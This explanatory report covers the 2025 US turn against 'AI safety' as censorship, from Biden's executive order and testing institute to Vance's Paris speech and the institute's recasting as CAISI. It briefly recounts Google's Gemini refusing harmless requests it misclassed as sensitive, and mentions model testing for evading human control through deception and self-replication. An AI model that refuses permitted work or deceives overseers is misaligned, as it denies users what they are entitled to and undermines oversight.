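# The 2025 US Federal Turn Against AI Safety as Censorship, and Its Effect on Developers' Incentives

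## What did AI safety mean in US policy before 2025?

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. The phrase entered American politics in 2023, soon after OpenAI's ChatGPT introduced the public to large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer almost any written request. Under President Joe Biden, the federal government built a modest AI safety policy consisting of an executive order, a testing institute and voluntary agreements with the leading developers. President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Over the following months, senior officials in his administration described much of AI safety as censorship, ideological bias, or an attempt by established companies to get rules that would protect them from competitors. Developers that had built safeguards into their models now had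 reason to worry that those safeguards would hurt their standing with the federal government.

Much of the dispute that followed depends on what people mean by "AI safety", a phrase with several meanings, and on technical and legal mechanisms that few of them described.

### Three kinds of harm

Some AI safety work aims to prevent severe risks: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily between people. Nearly everyone who asks is either curious or unable to act on the answer, but a good answer to the wrong person could lead to a great many deaths. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, acknowledged that much of this information is already public, which is the usual objection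 to withholding it. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that NIST was concerned that a model could help people without scientific training analyse and combine what they find.

Other safeguards limit harmful content, where the harm lies in the words themselves. For example, a user might ask a model for twenty jokes that demean a religious minority, ready to post under a news story. People disagree sharply about where satire ends and abuse begins, but most of both is lawful in the United States because the First Amendment protects nearly all hateful speech from government punishment. A developer whose model declines the request has made something close to an editorial choice.

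An employer might give a model 300 job applications and ask for the best twenty. The request is proper, and refusing it would help no one. But if the model marks down applicants whose names suggest a particular ethnic group, it treats groups unfairly, and people can detect this only by comparing many answers. Federal law already forbids discrimination in hiring, whatever tool the employer uses.

A person could consistently want strict safeguards against the virus request, want none against the jokes, and leave the hiring case to the courts. Official documents made that position awkward to state because they grouped the three concerns together. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI covered twelve categories of risk, including weapons information, hateful content and harmful bias, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence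 Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) had distinguished them more carefully. It listed "safe" and "fair" as separate traits of a trustworthy system and borrowed a narrow definition of "safe" from an international standard, under which a system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Under that definition, neither the jokes nor the biased shortlist would ordinarily be a safety matter.

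By September 2024, officials were using "AI safety" more broadly. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the government's new testing institute, told TIME in *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024) that "we take a really broad view of AI safety", and named privacy, synthetic content (images, audio or text made or altered by a machine) and national security.

### How a developer makes a model refuse

A model's refusal to answer or act can come from several layers of a product, and different people control each layer.

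The deepest of these is training. After its first training, a language model only continues text, and it will continue instructions for making a nerve agent as readily as any other text. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers. Next, people (or another model working from written guidelines) compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the main model until its answers score well. If the guidelines call for declining the nerve agent request, the main model learns to decline it and requests that resemble it. Because the resemblance is inexact, the model sometimes refuses a novelist's or toxicologist's request that nobody meant it to refuse.

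Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kelly's head of safety, Paul Christiano, helped invent it. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kelly described the method as a key driver of both AI development and AI safety. The same training on human preferences teaches a model to be useful, polite and clear. The model has no sharp internal boundary between its safeguards and the rest of its behavior, and whoever writes the guidelines influences both.

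The next layer is the system instructions, text that the model receives before the user's words. The developer writes some of it, and a business that builds on the model usually adds its own. For example, a bank may limit a chatbot to banking. Instructions take almost no effort to change, and a persistent user can sometimes get the model to ignore them.

Developers can also use separate filters, which are smaller programs that read the request, the draft answer or both, and block whatever they classify as dangerous. Because a filter doesn't change the main model, a developer can run one for the public and switch it off for a vetted laboratory.

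The last layer is the acceptable use policy, the contract terms on what customers may do with a model. It applies even when the model would carry out a prohibited request. A customer who uses the model for a prohibited purpose breaks the contract, and the developer can close the account.

A large buyer such as a government can negotiate the contract, write its own instructions and ask for a filter to be removed, all without changing the model. Changing what the model learned in training requires the developer's engineers, time and consent, unless the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone who downloads the weights can drop the filters, ignore the instructions and retrain the model to stop refusing.

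### The arrangement under President Biden

The oldest piece of federal AI safety policy came from Congress, which in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write guidance on managing AI risks. NIST released the resulting *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to the framework's website. The framework was voluntary, and NIST declined to prescribe how much risk is acceptable, leaving each organisation to decide. NIST wrote that development and deployment should cease where catastrophic risks are present, but there was no penalty for companies that continued.

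In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on safety and security from leading AI companies. On 30 October Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which became the centre of the policy and set out eight principles. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, with biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the pressing risks. Another committed the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights", and cited an earlier order on racial equity. The order therefore distinguished severe risks from unfair treatment, but addressed both in the same document. Even its definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as misuse.

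Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, classes it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. For model developers the important exception was a duty to report. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to impose it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for the sake of national defence. Companies had to tell the government about three things:

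- their training of the most powerful models, under way or planned, and how they protected it from intruders
- who held the finished models' weights, and how securely
- the results of red-team tests, and any measures taken in response

Until Commerce set better criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. Kelly told CSIS in July 2024 that most models then on the market had taken around 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the general threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

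The order's reporting duty covered a narrower set of harms than its rhetoric did. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the Federal Register text defines as large general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for instance by making weapons of mass destruction easier for non-experts to obtain, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Until NIST issued guidance, companies had to report test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The list did not include offensive jokes or biased shortlists. Companies did not have to pass any test or wait for permission before releasing a model.

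Two days after the signing, Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST. The Department of Commerce (2023) tasked it with developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-made content, and with providing places where researchers could evaluate new risks. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's note published the same day, included "mitigating algorithmic discrimination" in the remit. But the institute's July 2024 draft guidance for developers dealt with deliberate misuse, which Kelly explained as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the harms of synthetic content.

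AISI's best-known achievement came a month later, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

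AISI was "not a regulatory organization", Kelly told CSIS. It could not demand a model, delay a release, fine a company or tell a developer which requests a model should refuse. The reporting power under the Defense Production Act belonged to another part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had not finalised its rules at the time of the interview. The July guidance, with its seven objectives and 21 practices, was advice. AISI also had little money. Kelly told TIME that senators had said they gave her $10 million and should have given her $100 million. Her interviewer at CSIS estimated that the British institute had about $65 million a year.

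The arrangement also had a weak legal basis. A president can revoke an executive order with another, and Trump did so through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, according to the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. In a further order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told his advisers to review every policy and rule that agencies had adopted under the revoked order. The bill to establish AISI in statute was still pending when Kelly spoke to TIME in 2024. AISI continued after the revocation, but Commerce turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

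### Promises without legal force

The federal government required so little that most of the restraint on severe risks came from the companies. Anthropic published a voluntary safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In such a framework, a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and says how it will test for them. It then sets a threshold and commits to safeguards if a model crosses it, such as tighter security around the weights, stronger filters, or no release until those are in place.

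The developer writes the framework, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the text at any time, as several later did. Consumer law forbids deceptive claims, which makes a published promise slightly more binding, but before 2025 no federal statute required developers to make one. Keeping the promise takes staff and weeks of testing, can delay a release and give competitors an opening, and can lead to mistaken refusals that annoy paying customers.

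Kelly told CSIS that industry "has a real incentive to get this right", because an accident could set the whole field back. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, compared AI to electric cars, which few people would buy if they had a ten per cent chance of bursting into flames. The comparison works well for a model that gives a bank's customers false information, since the bank suffers and will buy elsewhere. It works much less well for severe risks. A burning car hurts its owner, but the victims of a biological weapon are mostly strangers to both the developer and the customer, and no buyer can tell from ordinary use whether a model would have helped to make one.

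A framework therefore depends on people inside and outside the company who can reward a developer for caution or punish it for carelessness. Corporate customers can do this. Allen imagined a bank's chief technology officer reading AISI's guidance and asking Google or Microsoft to prove that they follow it, and Kelly agreed that this was the idea. Staff also have influence, because experienced researchers are scarce and can leave for a competitor whose conduct they prefer. Members of the public can stop using a product or press their representatives for a law. All of these groups need information, which is why the July guidance urged companies to disclose their tests and safeguards. NIST acknowledged that using its framework would not by itself "provide the appropriate incentives".

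Governments are the most powerful audience for developers, acting as regulators, customers and critics. As a regulator, a government can require reports or forbid a release, though in a democracy it needs legal authority and usually some months of procedure. As a customer, it can insist on terms that no regulator has power to impose. Kelly described the US government as a potential buyer that would know what to ask of developers. Its officials are also critics, whose praise or attacks reach investors and other customers without any formal procedure. Under Biden, all three roles broadly encouraged more testing and disclosure, but the companies' agreements with AISI did not make that direction permanent. A new administration could go on testing the same models for weapons risks and buy them for its own departments, while treating some of their refusals as a defect.

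## How did AI safety come to be called censorship?

The idea that AI safety is a form of censorship grew out of two complaints. American conservatives had argued for years that social media companies removed lawful posts under pressure from officials. The second complaint arose in February 2024, when Google released an image generator that produced plainly false pictures of history. Republican politicians combined the two during that year's election campaign. By February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance spoke at a summit in Paris, they had begun to associate both complaints with the term "AI safety".

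### Google's false pictures

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its chatbot, Gemini, that drew pictures of people on request. Within three weeks, the pictures had caused an uproar. They included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024), and Gemini apparently would not draw white people. Google suspended the generation of all pictures of people on 22 February.

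A day later, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engineers had tuned the feature to avoid violent images, sexual images and pictures of real people. They had also tuned it to show a range of people, reasoning that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But they had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense, such as those set in a particular historical period. The model also became far more cautious than they intended, and refused harmless requests because it classified them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get an image that matches the request.

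Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the bias in some responses was "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2024). His remedies included better launch procedures, more evaluations and more red-teaming, which are standard AI safety methods.

Political slant in text is hard to prove, because it may show only across hundreds of answers. But anyone could see that these pictures were wrong and that somebody's choices about race had made them so. The episode is narrow evidence about AI safety in general, though, because the mistakes came from efforts to represent groups fairly and to avoid harmful content. Raghavan did not mention weapons or cyberattacks, or suggest that any government had asked for the tuning.

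### From social media to AI

The claim that the government was involved came from Congress. In the same month as the Gemini affair, the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee's Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, which investigated officials' dealings with technology companies, published an interim report on grants from the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that pays for much university research. Harriet Hageman, a member of the subcommittee, summarised the report in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. She wrote that it found university and non-profit teams had received multi-million-dollar grants to develop AI tools that would "censor online speech 'at scale'", and that the foundation had tried for years to hide its role.

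These tools were meant to help platforms and governments police what people post, which platforms call content moderation. With Gemini, users objected to what the model itself produced or declined to produce. People came to use the word "censorship" for both, and the subcommittee's work made this easier because it had already linked AI with censorship.

In May 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into the White House, the subcommittee's staff accused Biden's officials of a months-long campaign to coerce Facebook, Google and Amazon into suppressing books, videos and posts. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies by the end of 2021 in direct response to the administration's criticism. The companies could have made these changes because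 they were coerced or because they found the criticism persuasive, and a staff report from one party's majority presents only one side. Still, the accusation gave Republicans a model of how a government might control speech without passing a law, and in December 2024 the subcommittee applied that model to AI in a follow-up report that warned of "Censorship's Next Frontier".

### The platform and the January order

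Trump had linked AI safety to censorship before the committee did. At a rally late in 2023, he promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", as Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) recounts. The Republican Party (2024) added the repeal to its platform on 8 July 2024, writing that Biden's order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Republicans would instead support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

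The party did not explain which parts of the order it meant, and the Republican National Committee gave Defense One no further detail. "Radical Leftwing ideas" most likely referred to the order's commitment to racial equity. The reference to free speech is harder to explain, because the order did not address social media moderation beyond pushing for watermarks and other standards for AI-generated content. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected instead that Biden had claimed too much power over AI without Congress and so ruined the chance of a bipartisan law. Ipsos had found in late 2023 that over 70 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, including standards and tests for safe AI.

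An unnamed source at a technology trade association told the same outlet that repeal would probably change little except developers' continuing duty to report, because agencies had already met many of the order's deadlines. If the source was right, repeal would most affect the part of the order that dealt with severe risks and had the least to do with anyone's opinions.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to keep its lead, but he gave no example of either. The order does not contain the words "censorship" or "speech".

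In the order, Trump declared it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. His advisers on science, AI and national security were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with or hindered that policy. The agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed. The advisers also had 180 days to write an AI action plan, and the White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda governing AI inside federal agencies.

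This test did not distinguish between kinds of safety work, so a rule on weapons reporting and a rule on racial equity went into the same review. An official could defend weapons testing under the policy because it included national security, but somebody would have to make that case. Trump's order also called for AI without bias, by which he meant political slant. Three days earlier, he had revoked Biden's order, which had told agencies to test for bias. Before the election, David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had warned Defense One that without Biden's order agencies would be "flying blind" about whether their systems made decisions based on race or sex.

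By the end of the year, Trump was describing Biden's whole policy as an attack on the industry. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### Vance in Paris

Vance brought these strands together on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, in his first major policy speech as vice president. He said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025).

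People at such conferences, Vance began, are often "too self-conscious, too risk averse". To restrict AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He then set out four priorities:

- American AI would remain the world's gold standard, and the United States the partner of choice for other countries.
- The administration would avoid excessive regulation, which could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
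- AI must stay free from ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
- AI would create jobs for American workers and make them more productive, without replacing them.

Vance's main examples of regulation were two European laws, neither of them about AI. The first was the European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms. He described it as massive regulation about taking down content and "policing so-called misinformation". He accepted that governments should make the internet safe, but said it is one thing to stop a predator from preying on a child and "something quite different" to stop an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. The second was the GDPR, Europe's privacy law. He said that small firms face endless compliance costs under it and that some simply block European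 users.

His sharpest line about safety was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would depend on reliable power plants and chip factories. He also said the AI revolution would not happen if "massive players" used the technology to censor users or control their thoughts. The companies demanding the most aggressive regulation, he argued, were very often those that already had an advantage. He said that when such a company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company.

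Vance then said that governments, businesses and non-profits had promoted "downright ahistorical social agendas through AI". Without naming Google, he recalled image generators that depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He concluded that American AI systems would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' right to free speech.

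Vance applied the words "censor" and "censorship" to three actors: companies that might control their users, authoritarian governments that already do, and anyone who might turn American AI to the same purpose. He did not call AI safety as a whole a form of censorship. The two came to be equated partly because his remarks moved directly from companies seeking safety rules to false pictures of history, and partly because of news coverage. Deseret News (2025) reported that he had "deemed content moderation 'authoritarian censorship'", but in the transcript he used that phrase for what American AI must never become.

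He also left a good deal of room for safety work. He said the administration would protect AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and stop adversaries from getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end he told a story about the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution, and compared AI to weapons that can serve liberty but are dangerous in the wrong hands. He said his focus on opportunity did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". But he never mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI or loss of human control, so a listener could not tell whether work on those dangers counted as hand-wringing.

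### The unsigned declaration

More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's closing declaration, but the United States did not. The signatories promised to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", and to protect human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity, according to the Associated Press report *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). The declaration therefore put safety alongside the kind of social aims that Trump had denounced in January, and by signing it the United States would have endorsed both. The United Kingdom also declined to sign, but its government said the declaration was too vague about global governance and dealt too little with national security.

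In response, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", but agreed that Europe had to cut red tape. Macron presented Europe as a third way between the American and Chinese approaches. Adamson and Madhani also quoted Admiral Pierre Vandier, a NATO commander, as saying that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything".

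American business groups and free-market advocates were delighted by the speech. On the day Vance gave it, the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it for rejecting European regulation as both "risk-averse" and "speech-limiting", two objections that Vance had made separately. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, cared about economic growth and called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" after earlier safety-focused summits in Britain and South Korea. Supporters could therefore welcome the turn against safety without caring what chatbots say about race or history, which helps to explain how quickly the coalition formed.

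By this point, three claims had merged: that developers train models to slant their answers, that governments use safety rules to control speech, and that large companies use fears about safety to keep out rivals. Each claim needs different evidence, and they have very different implications for safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks.

### Models that slant their answers

Readers usually know a newspaper's politics and can buy a different paper. A chatbot answers in private, in the same even tone on every subject, and its users never see the guidelines that determine which answers it is trained to prefer. A small number of companies write those guidelines for hundreds of millions of people, so even a modest slant could shift opinion more than any editor could, without anyone breaking a law or intending to deceive. Google's engineers apparently wanted only to please a worldwide audience.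 Users who received a refusal could not find out why, and the company changed course only because the results were absurd enough to spread, so a subtler slant might have lasted for years.

This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on a private company's choices being censorship in the legal sense. Researchers have tried to measure how far chatbots leaned to one side.

The censorship argument doesn't apply to refusals to help with weapons. One way to test a model for political slant is to change only the political side of a request. If the model writes a flattering poem about one party's leader but declines to write one about the other's, it shows a slant. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent has no opposing side to swap in. The model refuses it whatever the user's politics, and the refusal doesn't deny anyone access to an opinion.

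However, a safeguard against weapons can unintentionally restrict opinion. A user might ask whether a laboratory accident could have started a pandemic, or whether governments should pay for research on dangerous viruses. Those are political questions, but a crude filter might block them because they contain the same words as a request for help making a weapon. The second error Raghavan described was of this type, because the model had classed harmless requests as sensitive. This is a reason to test such safeguards on political questions as well as dangerous ones.

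### Safety rules as control of speech

The case against governments is strongest if its proponents concede that Biden's AI policy had little legal force. According to the House committee, the White House changed what Facebook and Amazon carried without needing a statute, because criticism from powerful officials was enough. Influencing chatbots would be even easier. An official could ask a handful of developers to train their models never to write something, rather than ask a platform to remove a post that thousands of people have already read, and there would be no deleted post for anyone to discover.

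"Safety" would be the obvious word to use, because few companies want to argue against it and NIST's guidance had already listed hateful content alongside weapons information. The pressure could also come from abroad. The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) alleges that the European Commission held more than 100 closed-door meetings with platforms from 2020 and persuaded them to change their moderation rules worldwide, including for Americans. If a developer trains one model for every market, the strictest government could similarly influence the model's answers in all of them.

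In early 2025, the committee's supporters had no example of an official who had asked a developer to make a chatbot give a particular answer. The committee's evidence about pressure on companies concerned social media. Biden's order did not tell developers to refuse any request, and Divyansh Kaushik, a policy analyst who spoke to Defense One, described it as mostly "information gathering". The committee's supporters could fairly answer that informal pressure leaves little evidence.

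Of the three claims, this one comes closest to applying in principle to weapons safeguards. Instructions for making a weapon are information, so if Congress required developers to withhold them, the government would be deciding what people may learn. American courts are suspicious of laws that single out a subject, as well as laws that single out an opinion. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, because a model that writes working malicious code or breaks into a network itself does more than inform its user. Vance also assumes, when he distinguishes a predator from an unwelcome opinion, that a government may act against a concrete danger without becoming a censor, and an attacker who wants help with a virus is much closer to the predator.

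### Safety rules as protection for incumbents

Every safety rule costs money to follow, and much of that cost is the same whatever a company's size. A developer with thousands of staff can hire testers and lawyers from its ordinary budget, while a start-up with ten employees may have to give up its product. Large companies also employ the experts whom officials consult, so they tend to shape the rules. They can do so in good faith, since people who have spent years building elaborate safeguards will naturally think that everybody needs them. Fear helps the case for such rules because nobody can disprove a disaster that hasn't happened yet. In Vance's example, small firms block European users, so a law meant to protect people from powerful companies can leave them with fewer alternatives to those companies.

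This argument does apply to severe risks, because leading developers cite those risks when they ask for rules. White House officials later made the charge against Anthropic by name. Vance named no company in Paris, and the head of one large incumbent, OpenAI's Sam Altman, was arguing against more rules. He told Sky News during the summit that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to Adamson and Madhani. Altman's earlier record supports Vance's argument better than that remark does, because in May 2023 he urged the Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models.

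Biden's reporting requirement was a poor example of the problem. Its general threshold was high enough that the requirement would apply to the richest developers first and spare the "startups and the grad students" whom Vance promised to protect. A smaller laboratory could more easily have crossed the threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, though, which was much lower.

Even when a rule protects incumbents, the danger it addresses may be real. Drug trials keep small firms out of medicine, but they also keep harmful drugs off the market. The right response to regulatory capture is to examine who pays for a rule, and perhaps to exempt small developers or fund their tests. The capture argument doesn't apply to safeguards that a company adopts voluntarily. If a developer filters its own model's advice on pathogens, it takes on an expense and annoys customers in ways its rivals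 avoid. Capture is also a separate issue from censorship, because a rule could entrench the largest companies without changing any answer their models give.

### A pathogen filter and an opinion filter

Defenders of weapons safeguards can answer the charge of censorship by arguing that a filter that blocks advice on making a virus more contagious does not control viewpoints, because people remain free to hold and argue any opinion about viruses, laboratories or the government. The filter withholds only practical help with a very small set of acts that hardly anyone defends.

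Critics have a stronger answer to this than the one they usually give. The same company writes both kinds of rule, often through the same process, and outsiders can inspect neither. By Raghavan's account, for example, Google tuned a single feature both to avoid violent and sexual images and to show a range of people, and the resulting model refused requests nobody had meant to forbid. Once a company can make a model refuse requests and the public is used to refusals, the company can easily extend them to opinions. A promise to use refusals only for pathogens relies on the company's restraint, and Google had misjudged its own product badly enough to withdraw part of it in February 2024.

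The counter-reply shows that abuse is possible and that outsiders need some way to check for it, but not that the safeguards are the same thing. A postal service that can intercept a parcel bomb can also open a dissident's letters, and the remedy is to control what it may open. The Gemini affair is also weak evidence about pathogen filters, since it involved images and a layer of tuning that Google described as mistaken. A developer can also leave a separate weapons filter in place while retraining the main model to answer political questions more evenly.

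When officials complain, the effect on safety depends on which layer a developer changes. Rewriting narrow guidelines on history or politics need not weaken protection against weapons requests, but training the model to refuse less overall may also make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. A developer that relied on the Paris speech for guidance would have known that the administration disliked AI images of George Washington as a black man, but would have had to guess what else officials wanted changed.

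## What safety work did the government keep in 2025?

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI, the government's testing institute, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told CAISI to find out whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. Yet in the same announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he attacked the usual national security justification for such testing. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This went further than Trump and Vance, who had complained about bias and censorship but said little about severe risks.

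Lutnick did not say which standards he meant, or who had been censored. AISI could not regulate, and developers were free to ignore its guidance. He may have meant Biden's reporting duty, because it rested on a national defence law, but Trump had already revoked the order behind it. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, has made a more specific charge about AISI's consortium of outside companies, universities and other organisations, whose members were to promote AI "fairness" and "trustworthy and responsible AI". According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz believes the real aim was a regulatory framework "that could be used for policing speech". But that accusation concerns harmful content and unfair treatment of groups, and has little to do with national security.

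A day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because CAISI would hold AI systems to national security standards that would no longer limit innovators. Lutnick's statement is consistent if he objected only to the use of national security as a pretext and still wanted tests for real threats. Either way, the tasks he gave CAISI are better evidence of his policy than his complaint is.

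### From AISI to CAISI

Lutnick told CAISI to:

- write guidelines on the security of AI systems with the rest of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security
- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition
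- look for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in adversaries' AI
- coordinate test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international standards.

Much of this had already been AISI's job. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the body's primary role appeared "more or less the same". A Biden directive had made AISI the primary point of contact for AI developers for voluntary testing of their models before and after release. Lutnick gave CAISI the same role in nearly the same words, but changed the purpose of the testing from "safety, security, and trustworthiness" to "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial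 AI.

Lutnick's list dropped some of AISI's subjects. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, then AISI's director, stressed watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real content. Lutnick did not mention watermarks, discrimination or privacy. He also left out loss of human control, which Biden's order had covered through its references to deception and self-replication. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This wording allows for other dangers, but anyone who wants to study one would have to show that it is real.

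| | AISI, until June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Tests and guidance on misuse and national security; synthetic content; cooperation with allied institutes | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; security guidance; assessment of foreign models; opposition to foreign regulation |
| Staff | Almost all on probation in early 2025 | No number in Lutnick's announcement |
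| Budget | Up to $10 million a year under existing law | No sum in Lutnick's announcement |
| Agreements | Voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024) | Instruction to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Published work | Draft guidance on misuse (July 2024) | Evaluations of DeepSeek (September 2025) and Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) |

Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 per cent in the 2024 financial year and kept the cut for 2025, as a coalition noted in a letter to the House that Public Knowledge (2025) published in May. The coalition asked Congress to grant NIST the extra $47.7 million the agency wanted for AI research, standards and testing.

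### The threat to AISI's staff

Four months before Lutnick's announcement, AISI had seemed likely to close. On the first day of Trump's term, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and much easier to dismiss than other civil servants. Nearly all of AISI's staff were probationary, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). In mid-February, news outlets reported that the administration was targeting the institute. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for". The administration had also not invited AISI's employees to the Paris summit. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) cautioned that nobody yet knew whether officials objected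 to the employees' work or just found them easy to fire.

The mass firing did not happen. A week later, Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported, citing sources, that the department might spare technical staff, including everyone at AISI. The sources also said that the institute was still working on national security issues with the most advanced models, and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. By 6 March the personnel office had amended its memo to say that it was not directing agencies to fire anyone.

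NIST as a whole faced job cuts. The Jackpot's *House Members Press Commerce Secretary Lutnick on DOGE-related Job Cuts at NIST* relays a report that 22 members of Congress asked Lutnick to explain the dismissal of 70 probationary workers there. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* put the number of planned layoffs at 497, many of them in a programme that subsidises American chip factories. AISI also lost its director early in the year. This hurt the new organisation because it depended on personal trust with a few developers, even though most of its engineers apparently kept their jobs.

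Many of AISI's supporters were neither Democrats nor safety campaigners. Axios' sources said three Republican senators, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, had resisted gutting NIST. Before Trump took office, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. In March, technology trade associations warned Lutnick that cuts at NIST would damage American leadership in AI. They also noted in their letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), that the agency's AI work had begun in Trump's first term. On 23 May, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, urged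 Commerce to give AISI a larger role against Chinese AI. Eleven days later, Lutnick made assessing adversaries' AI systems part of CAISI's mandate.

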